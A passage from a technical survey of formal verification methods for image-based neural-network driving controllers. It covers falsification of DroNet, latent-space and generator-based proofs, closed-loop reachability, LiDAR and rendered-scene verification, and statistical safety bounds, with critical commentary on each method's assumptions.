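where P is the collision probability and A the steering angle. The input set contains every image that DroNet accepts. They wrote ten properties of this kind, each with its own range of probabilities and its own limit on the angle.

Their tool, DNNF, searches for violations. It does so by turning the property into a classification problem, since most existing attack programs work only on classifiers. A violation needs a low collision probability together with an angle either above 5 degrees or below −5, which gives two separate problems. For each one, DNNF adds a few neurons to the end of DroNet that measure how far an image is from being a violation. In the problem for angles above 5 degrees, the measure is essentially

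ReLU(P(x) − 0.1) + ReLU(5 − A(x)).

An image with a collision probability of 0.3 and an angle of 2 degrees scores 0.2 + 3 = 3.2. An attack program then changes the pixels step by step to lower the score, and a score of zero means it has found a violation.

Two of the six search methods, PGD and BIM, found violations of all ten DroNet properties within the one-hour limit. The four verifiers could not run on DroNet because they did not support its residual blocks. The search methods were also tested on two steering networks, the small DAVE and the 82,669-neuron copy of DAVE-2, with 50 pixel-ball properties each. Together they found violations in 82 of the 100 problems, and the verifiers found 33 of those 82 and no others. TensorFuzz, which changes images at random, found none, probably because there are 30,000 input values to explore.

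DNNF cannot prove a property. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) describes it as a tool that only attempts to find counterexamples.

The ten DroNet violations are real outputs of the network, but they are weak evidence about how it would fly a drone. Almost every point in [0, 1]⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ is visual noise, and nothing in the attack restricts it to images that look like streets. DroNet's two outputs may be consistent on every street and still contradict each other on noise, which was not in its training data.

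The property is also open to doubt. A drone following a street round a sharp corner may need to turn by more than 5 degrees even when nothing is in its way. The condition P(x) ≤ 0.1 also refers to DroNet's own estimate, not to the street. If the network fails to detect a wall and steers the drone straight at it, the two outputs agree and the property holds.

### Allowing only images that a generator can produce

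One way to exclude noise is to restrict the verifier to images from a generative model, a network trained to produce images like those in a dataset. *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) mostly uses variational autoencoders. These have an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called latent variables, and a decoder, which turns such a list back into an image. Training pushes the latent variables towards a standard normal distribution, so random draws from that distribution should decode to plausible images.

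Toledo and colleagues placed the decoder M in front of the network N and restated the property over the latent variables z:

for every z in [−c, c]ᵈ: N(M(z)) satisfies the output condition,

where d is the number of latent variables and c sets how many standard deviations the proof covers. For the DroNet property, the verifier would check that whenever P(M(z)) is at most 0.1, A(M(z)) lies within 5 degrees of zero. A counterexample is then a list of latent variables, and running the decoder on it gives an image that people can inspect.

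The detailed comparison used a small classifier of clothing photographs and 20 properties that, like DroNet's, apply to every possible image. One property requires the network to rank "sandal" above "shirt" whenever it classifies an image as a sneaker. Toledo and colleagues ran four search methods and three verifiers five times on each property, with and without a decoder. They measured how realistic each counterexample was by how closely a larger autoencoder could reproduce it. The median similarity rose from below 0.1 without the decoder to above 0.6 with it. Many of the counterexamples found with the decoder were recognisable as boots, trousers or sandals, whereas the search methods found only noise without it.

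The decoder also made some proofs possible. None of the verifiers proved any of the properties without it, but nnenum proved the property in 25 of its 100 runs with it.

These proofs relied on a decoder with two latent variables and one hidden layer of 24 neurons, which Toledo and colleagues kept small so that every verifier could process it. Two variables can describe only a small part of the variety in clothing. For DroNet, they used generative models with 512 latent variables and between 4,608 and 3.84 million neurons. A verifier would have to analyse these neurons together with DroNet's own 475,000.

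The range of latent variables also becomes harder to choose as their number grows. A range of three standard deviations includes 99.5 per cent of random draws when there are two variables, but only about 25 per cent when there are 512, because a single value outside the range excludes the whole draw. Covering 99 per cent would take about 4.3 standard deviations. The range also contains combinations in which hundreds of variables are extreme at once, which practically never occur in random draws. The decoder may turn these into images that look nothing like a street, which would again produce meaningless counterexamples.

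A successful proof applies to the network combined with the decoder. A real photograph almost never exactly matches a decoded image, because the decoder smooths over detail and may omit rare scenes. If the training data contain few roadworks, the decoder may be unable to produce any, and the proof will not cover them. The method also limits the images to plausible ones but does not by itself identify which ones show, for example, a road that bends left.

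### Sorting the generated images by steering command

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) sorts regions of the latent space by steering command. In its method, SEVIN, a property applies to the region for a range of commands, such as right turns.

They record images and steering commands while CARLA's autopilot drives round a single-lane track, and reduce the images to 80 by 64 greyscale pixels. Their autoencoder compresses these 5,120 values into eight latent variables. To build the region for right turns, they collect the latent variables of the right-turn images, keep those within two standard deviations of the mean, and take the smallest convex shape that contains them. They can enlarge the shape slightly to include borderline cases. Finally, they join the decoder to the steering network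 and pass both to the verifier α,β-CROWN.

They stated five properties. Two require the command to be negative throughout the region for negative commands and positive throughout the region for positive commands. The other three require it to stay between −0.4 and −0.1, between −0.1 and 0.1, or between 0.1 and 0.4 throughout the region for that range. They checked two networks, NvidiaNet and the much deeper ResNet18. For the tests with altered brightness and motion blur, they trained new autoencoders on a mixture of original and altered images. The table shows how many of the five properties held.

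| Images | NvidiaNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5 | 5 |
| Brightness 80 to 120% | 4 | 5 |
| Brightness 60 to 140% | 4 | 5 |
| Brightness 50 to 150% | – | 3 |
| Blur over 1 or 2 pixels | 5 | 5 |
| Blur over 3 or 4 pixels | 4 | 5 |
| Blur over 5 or 6 pixels | – | 5 |

All but one of the proofs took less than a second. Parameshwaran and Wang count a property as unsatisfied whenever the verifier fails to confirm it, so a property listed as unsatisfied in the table may still be true.

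For comparison, they verified the two sign properties under brightness changes directly on the pixels, which took about 7 to 11 times as long as with SEVIN. The speed is useful, but the two methods do not cover the same images. The direct method lets every pixel vary within limits, while SEVIN allows only what eight latent variables can express.

The more serious question is what "right turn" means. Parameshwaran and Wang describe the labels as the commands that the simulator recorded, but one of their formulas groups images by the range in which the network's own output falls. Under that definition, the property requires the network to steer right in a region built from images on which it already steers right. A network that steered the wrong way in every bend could pass, because the images would be grouped by its wrong outputs.

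With the autopilot's commands as labels, the property compares the network with an outside reference, but then the complete success on unaltered images is surprising. An image with a recorded command of 0.11 would have to produce an output of at least 0.1, and a small prediction error could break that limit. Either the regions leave out most of the borderline images, or the network's own outputs helped to define the regions.

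Even reliable labels would describe the steering command rather than the road. A car that has drifted left on a straight road must steer right, so its camera image would be labeled a right turn. The regions may also contain images that do not fit their label. Parameshwaran and Wang argue that every point between two right-turn images in the latent space decodes to another right-turn image, but this does not follow for a nonlinear decoder. They could test this assumption by looking at decoded images.

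As with the clothing classifier, the proof covers the network joined to the decoder. Parameshwaran and Wang partly address the gap between decoded and original images by assuming that replacing an original with its decoded version changes the steering command by at most ε, and they aim for an ε of about 1 per cent of the command. Measuring this change on recorded images does not bound it for unrecorded ones.

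### Rules about objects

Traffic rules usually refer to objects, such as cars, lights and pedestrians. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2023), in *Deeper Notions of Correctness in Image-Based DNNs*, propose stating properties of image networks in the same terms. For example, a property could require the steering command to stay the same when a parked car changes colour. This change may alter thousands of pixels by large amounts, which would put it outside any small pixel ball around the original image, but it should not affect the driving.

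The paper sets out a plan for future research and does not verify a driving network. Its feasibility study was a search for failures, and it showed that changing the skin colour of people in photographs could alter the output of a network that classifies gender. Proving that a driving network is unaffected by a car's colour would require a description of every acceptable way to repaint the car, which would probably have to come from a generative model.

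Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, do obtain proofs about road rules, although for braking and not for steering. They trained two networks with six layers each on dashcam images from ROAD-R, a dataset of 22 annotated driving videos. One network estimates the probability that the image shows a red light and the probability that a car is in front. The other chooses between braking and accelerating. The networks should together obey two rules:

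- if there is a red light or a car in front, brake
- either brake or accelerate, but never both.

A short formula converts the networks' outputs into the probability that both rules hold:

p = p(brake) + p(accelerate) · (1 − p(red light)) · (1 − p(car in front)).

If the probabilities are 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car in front, then p is 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.4 · 0.2 = 0.724. The formula uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so Manginas and colleagues could attach it to the two networks and run an ordinary verifier on the combination. For each test image, the verifier had to show that p stays above 0.5 for every image in a pixel ball around it.

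They selected 3,143 frames in which the recorded car obeyed the rules and kept a fifth of them for testing. Each image has 230,400 input values. The verifier used plain interval arithmetic and took about 0.09 seconds per image. The table gives the share of test images with a proof and converts the radius to grey levels, assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Radius of the pixel ball | In grey levels | Proved |
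|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.003 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 0.013 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 0.026 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 0.13 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0% |

If the assumption about the scale is right, each of these balls is too small to contain a second image that an ordinary file of the same size could store. Running the two networks once on the original image would then give nearly the same information as the proof.

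Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds, so the fall to zero does not show that the networks break the rules. The rules add little to this looseness, since Manginas and colleagues got nearly identical results when they bounded the formula exactly. They expect tighter bounds and special training to allow larger changes.

The result is a proof about two networks joined to a fixed formula. The formula is exact, but its terms refer to the detector's outputs. If the detector misses a red light and the other network accelerates, the probabilities might be 0.01 for a red light, 0.01 for a car in front and 0.99 for accelerating. Then p is about 0.98, so the rules appear to hold even though the car runs the light. A network that always brakes also satisfies both rules on every image.

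The detector is unnecessary for a pixel ball around a recorded image. The ROAD-R frames already have labels for red lights and cars in front, and changes this small cannot remove either from the scene. The verifier could therefore take the label as given and require braking throughout the ball. Similarly, a person could label a recorded image "left bend", and the verifier could try to prove N(x) ≤ 0 for every image in the ball around it. That proof would involve only the steering network and its condition would refer to the road, but it would apply to only one view of one bend.

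## Can it be proved that the car stays in its lane?

A proof that the car stays in its lane is possible only if a mathematical model replaces the real camera. The closest published result is for lane following in the CARLA simulator, where a trained network replaces the camera and generates grey images of 8 by 16 pixels. The proof covers a sample of starting positions, and statistics extend the safety claim to the rest.

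### Each command changes the next image

The proofs in the previous sections concern images recorded, rendered or generated in advance. On the road, the network's command moves the car, and the car's new position determines the next image.

Suppose a verifier has proved that the front-wheel angle is never more than half a degree wrong on images recorded along the centre of a lane. By the drift formula, Ghalan's simulated car could still leave its lane after 2.4 seconds if all the errors were in the same direction. In practice the network would probably steer back as the view changed, but the proof does not cover the views from a drifting car, because they are not among the recorded images. Ghalan's route-averaged limit does not cover those views either.

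### The closed loop in symbols

To prove that the car stays in its lane, one has to follow the car, the camera and the network together. On a straight road, two numbers describe the car's state s well enough. One is its sideways position p relative to the lane centre, with right as positive. The size of p is the cross-track error. The other is the heading error θ, the angle between the car and the road. At each time step t,

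xₜ = C(sₜ, wₜ)

uₜ = N(xₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ).

C is the camera, which turns the state s and the surrounding conditions w (light, weather, place along the road) into an image x. N is the steering network and u its command, here a front-wheel angle. The function f describes the car's motion. In the simplified model used earlier it is

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + v Δ sin θₜ

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + (v Δ / L) tan uₜ,

where v is the speed, Δ the length of a time step and L the distance between the axles. The unsafe set U contains the states in which the car is outside its lane, which for Ghalan's car means |p| > 0.668 metres. The property is then:

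for every start s₀ in I, all conditions w₀, w₁, … in W and every t from 0 to T: sₜ is not in U.

The network's weights, the equations of motion and the unsafe set are available in a form a verifier can use, but the camera function C is not, because it would have to give the value of every pixel for every position of the car and every condition in W. The ARCH-COMP benchmarks avoid this problem by letting the controller read the state directly, so C(s, w) = s.

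### One step of a reachability computation

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the car could be in after one step, then uses that set as the start of the next step. If none of the sets overlaps U, the property holds.

Take Ghalan's car again, with a speed of 8.94 metres per second, axles 3.005 metres apart and a command every 0.1 seconds. Suppose it is between 0.20 and 0.25 metres right of the centre and points between 0 and 1 degree further to the right. The verifier needs limits on all the images that the camera could produce from these states. It then bounds the network's output on those images. Say it finds that the command is between 1 and 3 degrees to the left. The equations of motion give the new limits:

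- position: from 0.20 + 0.894 · sin 0° = 0.20 metres to 0.25 + 0.894 · sin 1° ≈ 0.27 metres
- heading: from 0° − 0.89° = −0.89° to 1° − 0.30° = 0.70°.

The heading range has grown from 1 degree to about 1.6. Some of that growth is an artefact of the calculation, which combines every state in the box with every command, even though a car at the right edge of the box would probably get a stronger command to the left than one at the left edge.

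A simpler example shows how quickly such over-estimates accumulate. Suppose the network always moves the car halfway back to the centre, so the position after one step is p − p/2. Cars that start within 40 centimetres of the centre are within 20 centimetres after one step and 10 after two. A verifier that bounds the position and the correction separately has to allow for a car at 40 centimetres moving another 20 outwards, so its bound grows to 60 centimetres after one step and 90 after two. Because 90 centimetres is more than the 67 available, the verifier returns "unknown", even though the car is heading for the centre.

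Cutting the starting range into pieces 1 centimetre wide helps only for a while. The computed range for each piece still becomes 1.5 times as wide at every step, and at the thirteenth step it becomes wider than the lane.

A better remedy is to keep a formula that links the correction to the position. If the formula shows that the correction is within 5 centimetres of half the displacement, the accumulated uncertainty never exceeds 10 centimetres, however many steps follow. A verifier can also analyse several steps as one large network, which preserves these links but takes more computation. Alternatively, it can work backwards from the unsafe set to find the states that could lead to it.

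### A laser scanner instead of a camera

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, avoided the camera altogether. Their racing car, one tenth the size of a real one, steers by LiDAR, a scanner that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along many laser rays. In a hallway with flat walls, each reading has a simple formula,

reading = d / cos φ,

where d is the distance to the wall and φ the angle between the ray and a line at right angles to the wall.

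The formula is short but hard to handle in reachability analysis. With a wall 0.75 metres away, turning the car so that φ goes from 10 to 11 degrees changes the reading by about 2 millimetres, while going from 80 to 81 degrees changes it by 48 centimetres. Near a corner, a ray may also hit either of two walls, so the verifier has to follow each possibility separately.

The property was that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range would stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one right-hand turn. The car had a constant throttle and a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second. The networks had two layers of 64 or 128 neurons and learned to steer by trial and error in simulation, using one of two training methods, DDPG or TD3.

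Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve networks that used 21 laser rays, compared with 1,081 in a full scan, and their verifier, Verisig, proved the property for ten of them. They had to cut the starting range into pieces 2 or 5 millimetres wide, and each piece took between 1.1 and 6.4 hours on average. Verisig spent only about a tenth of that time on the network and the rest on the car and the laser readings. With 41 rays, it handled 98 of 100 pieces for one network, leaving small gaps in the proof. It did not finish for a larger 41-ray network or for either network with 61 rays.

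The team then drove the real car ten times with each 21-ray network in a hallway of the same dimensions, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then without covers. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

| Training method and layer size | Networks with a proof | Safe runs, reflections covered | Safe runs, hallway unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 | 2 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
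| DDPG, 128 | 2 of 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| TD3, 64 | 3 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3, 128 | 3 of 3 | 27 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The proofs assume that every ray returns the correct distance. A real ray that hits a shiny surface can bounce away, and the scanner reports that nothing is there. One verified DDPG network hit a wall in all ten runs in the unmodified hallway. When the team removed five random rays near the turn in simulation, it crashed in about three quarters of the runs.

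The figures from Ivanov and colleagues only weakly support their claim that the proofs correlate strongly with safe driving when few rays reflect. The covered hallway was easy for all twelve networks: the ten with a proof were safe in 90 of 100 runs, and the two without one were safe in 19 of 20. The size of the pieces was more informative. All six TD3 networks passed with 5-millimetre pieces, while three of the four DDPG proofs needed 2-millimetre pieces, which suggests that these networks reacted more sharply to small changes.

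### Scenes made of triangles

A computer-graphics program is an exact camera function for the scene it draws. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues used this to verify a simulated drone that follows a road. The scene consists of coloured triangles. The drone's network takes a colour image of 49 by 49 pixels and chooses "left", "straight" or "right".

Their method relies on pixels having a finite size. If the camera moves by a tiny amount, every corner of every triangle usually stays in the same pixel and the image does not change at all. Let the camera be at sideways position x and depth z, and a corner at x₀ and z₀. With focal length l and pixel width q, the corner appears in pixel column a exactly when

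a · q · (z − z₀) ≤ l · (x₀ − x) < (a + 1) · q · (z − z₀).

These inequalities are linear in x and z, and the pixel rows give similar ones. The inequalities for all the corners define a region where the camera always produces the same image. The program can therefore run the network once and apply its command to the whole region. It needs no verifier for the network, which can be of any size or type.

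The proof is difficult because there are so many regions. For the drone's camera, a corner 10 metres away crosses into the next pixel column after at most 15 centimetres of sideways movement. With a hundred corners, one crosses every millimetre or two on average.

The team's tool, AirVerif, started from cubes 1 centimetre wide and checked a flight of about ten metres. Its basic version reached the 30-minute time limit in half of the 18 test cases. A second version, which merges regions that get the same command, decided all 18 and took between 3 and 40 minutes for each proof of safety. In the scene with the most edges, 786, it could prove safety only after the team cut the starting cube to a quarter of its volume.

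In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues replaced the exact regions with interval images. An interval image stores a lowest and a highest value for each pixel, chosen so that every image from a given region lies between them. These bounds account for depth. For example, if a red triangle is at most 10.5 metres away throughout the region and always covers a certain pixel, a green triangle at least 20 metres away cannot affect that pixel.

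An interval image is a pixel ball with a separate limit for each pixel, so α,β-CROWN can determine which of the three directions the network might output. The new tool, CamVerif, follows each of these possible directions. If one leads to a collision, CamVerif splits the region into smaller pieces to check whether the collision is real.

CamVerif decided all 28 cases in which the target was at most 10.5 metres away, including 13 on which AirVerif hung. The largest scene was a model of London streets with 95,850 edges. In five further cases with the target 25.5 metres away, CamVerif had no answer after 20 hours.

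CamVerif ran for more than three days and examined 403 regions to prove safety in another London scene, which has 68,400 edges. According to the published counts, the interval images ruled out none of the three directions in any region, and no path led to a collision. The proof would therefore hold for any network that chooses among those directions, including one that chooses at random.

Both methods assume a perfect camera and a world made up of exactly these triangles, with fixed colours and nothing moving. Sensor noise would make the first method unusable, since no two images from a real camera are identical. Interval images could allow for noise with slightly wider limits.

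For a car, the most serious restriction is that the camera always points in the same direction. The drone slides left or right without turning, but a car has to turn to move sideways, and its heading strongly affects what the camera sees. Habeeb and colleagues leave changes of orientation to future work.

### Rendering with guaranteed limits

Newer methods do allow the camera to turn. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, compute limits on every image from a continuous range of positions and rotations. Their scenes consist of soft coloured blobs called Gaussian splats, which software can fit to photographs of a real place. They report that their method is 2 to 14 times as fast as an earlier method for scenes made of triangles, with similar precision.

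*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) deals with flat surfaces. A homography is the formula that converts one view of a flat surface into another. The paper derives it from the camera's three position coordinates and three rotation angles, then computes guaranteed limits for each pixel. The approach might suit lane markings because a road is nearly flat. However, it would distort cars and poles, as NVIDIA's warped training images did.

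Limits on the image cover only the first half of a closed-loop step. Estornell and colleagues complete the step by passing their pixel limits through the controller and the equations of motion to get limits on future states. Their method therefore has all the parts of a lane-keeping proof, but they tried it only on simple simulated tasks.

Another approach is to work backwards from the image to the camera's position. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) does this with guaranteed bounds on the position, and describes the problem as largely unexplored. A conventional controller could then steer using the certified position, so the verifier would not have to analyse a steering network.

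None of these methods shows how closely the scene model matches the real place. The guaranteed limits apply only to the model, and a splat model can miss a new pothole or a wet patch.

### A trained network as the camera

If no scene model is available, a network can learn the camera function from examples. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. (Sydney Katz, the lead author, is not the Katz who developed Reluplex.) As in the LinearizeNN benchmark, a generator G turns the aircraft's state s and two numbers z describing the surroundings into a picture for the controller N. The combined network N(G(s, z)) has four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

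With few inputs, a verifier can divide the whole state space into cells. Katz and colleagues divided sideways position and heading into 128 ranges each, which gave 16,384 cells. For each cell, they computed the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of z. They then used the equations of motion, which are the same as those for the car above, to find the cells that the aircraft might enter next.

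The program then marks every cell outside the runway as unsafe. Next, it marks every cell from which the aircraft might enter a marked cell, and repeats this step until nothing changes. An aircraft that starts in any unmarked cell stays on the runway indefinitely.

The unmarked cells cover every position on the runway, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. A second calculation shows that an aircraft starting within 10 degrees of the runway's direction is near the centre after 16 seconds and stays there.

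As with the decoders described earlier, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which here are grey and 8 by 16 pixels. The original camera images were in colour and 200 by 360 pixels, as Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) note in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. The training images came from a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway.

Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of z from ±1 to ±0.8 after their first verification results revealed strange images near the edge of the range. This is a reasonable repair for a faulty camera model, but it means the team adjusted the set of images covered by the proof after seeing the first results.

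The generator was checked by calculating how far each of the 10,000 training images was from the nearest image it could produce. The worst mismatch for the generator used was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge. These distances are useful evidence, but the proof does not include them.

### Lane following from pixels

Ma (2024), in *Towards Verified Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Lane-Following*, a master's thesis at Washington University in St. Louis, brought the generator approach to lane following in CARLA. The follow-up by Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, includes the mismatch between generator and camera in the theorem. It assumes that for every state s and all surroundings w, some value of z satisfies

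‖C(s, w) − G(s, z)‖ ≤ ε.

If the verifier allows every generated image to change by up to ε, the computed sets also contain every state the car could reach with the real camera.

The generator was trained on 20,000 simulated images from several towns and weather conditions, with the car up to 0.8 metres from the lane centre and up to 8.6 degrees off the road's direction. It has ten extra inputs for light, road texture and surroundings, and it also produces grey images of 8 by 16 pixels. Ma and colleagues follow the car over K steps and compute the bounds with α,β-CROWN, whereas SEVIN used a decoder to bound single commands.

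The controller was also trained to be easier to verify. It first learned to imitate a conventional controller. The second phase of training penalised wide bounds on the car's future position, first over short sequences and then over longer ones. This phase also returned more often to starting states from which safety was hard to prove.

The verifier did not cover the whole range of starting states. It took 2,000 of them at random and tried to prove, for each one, that the car would stay in its lane for K steps whatever the values of z. If V of N attempts succeed, then with confidence 1 − δ the share of safe starting states is at least

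V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)).

With 2,000 starting states and 95 per cent confidence, the second term is 3 percentage points. If 1,800 proofs succeed, at least 87 per cent of starting states are safe. If all 2,000 succeed, the bound rises to 97 per cent, and a sharper formula for that case would give about 99.85 per cent.

This guarantee is partly a proof and partly a statistic. It holds in the worst case over everything the generator can vary, but only for a share of the starting states. The network trained this way had higher guaranteed shares than networks trained with three earlier methods.

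The weak point is the assumption about ε, which nobody can check for every state and all surroundings. Ma and colleagues give no measured value for ε, but argue that the assumption will hold with enough data and a sufficiently flexible generator. For a small car in a miniature city, they adapted the CARLA generator using 400 photographs they had labelled by hand. The guarantee for that car depends on those photographs representing every view it might encounter.

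### Emergency braking in 2026

The largest closed-loop results with a generated camera image now concern braking. Cai, Fan and Bak introduced a benchmark in which a car has to stop before a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and another uses this estimate and the speed to choose how hard to brake, 20 times a second. A grid divides the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

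Using a grey image generator, Cai and colleagues left 38 per cent of the cells undecided. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, decided all of them. They first ran simulations to look for a crash from each cell, then tried the proof methods that need less computation, and used those that need more only where the first ones failed. More than half of the proofs came from working backwards from the crash states.

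| Camera model | Cells proved safe | Cells containing a crash | Undecided | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey generator, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 hours |
| Grey generator, 2026 method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 hours |
| Colour model, 2026 method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 hours |

Some of the crashes may be unavoidable, because a car travelling at 20 metres per second in this benchmark needs about 25 metres to stop even with full braking. No controller could prevent a crash from a shorter distance.

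The complete result uses the poorer camera model, the grey generator. On images it was not trained on, its output had a structural similarity of 0.449 to the simulator's images, where 1 is a perfect match. It reproduces the average brightness but loses most of the structure. The new colour model reaches 0.823 with about 29,000 parameters. Its extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so a reader can tell which conditions a proof covers. The verifier lets these conditions change freely from one image to the next, which is a stricter test than a real drive, where the light usually changes slowly.

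For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's original distance estimator, which uses the attention mechanism found in transformers, with a convolutional network. The original is more than twice as accurate, but the verifier could prove only 10 cells with it in about ten hours, compared with 120 for the replacement. They also say that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera, and they trained and tested it only on simulated images.

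### Modelling the error instead of the image

A verifier can work without images if it has a limit on the perception error. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-Based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) replaced the camera and the lane-detection network with a much simpler function that maps the car's true state to a range of possible estimates. They proved that the car is safe with any estimate in that range, then measured on images how often the real network's estimate falls inside it.

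For example, if the car that moves halfway back to the centre acts on an estimate of its position that is wrong by up to e, its new distance from the centre is at most half the old one plus e/2. A car that starts inside the lane therefore stays there as long as e is no more than 67 centimetres. This proof gives engineers a limit on the perception error, but they still have to test whether the real network stays within it in every light. Habeeb and colleagues object that neither this method nor image generators give an exact guarantee about the original system.

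Some networks are only one part of a larger program, which may check or override their commands. In *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks* (2021), Christakis, Eniser and colleagues analyse the network and the program together. Their method uses limits on the program's variables to narrow the network's possible inputs, and uses limits on the network's outputs to analyse the program. They tested it on 26 versions of a simplified driving task on a grid. The network's inputs are numbers such as position and velocity, so the proofs assume that these are correct and don't cover the camera.

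Statistical methods can keep the full image, because they only need to run the simulator. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, studied steering networks in CARLA whose weights are random instead of fixed, so that repeated runs on one image show how uncertain the network is. They estimated the probability that the car stays safe for a limited time in a given scenario. By the formula above, 738 simulated drives are enough to estimate this probability to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the size of the network or the image. The estimate applies to a real car only if CARLA's images can stand in for the real camera's and real drives begin in the same mixture of situations as the simulated ones.
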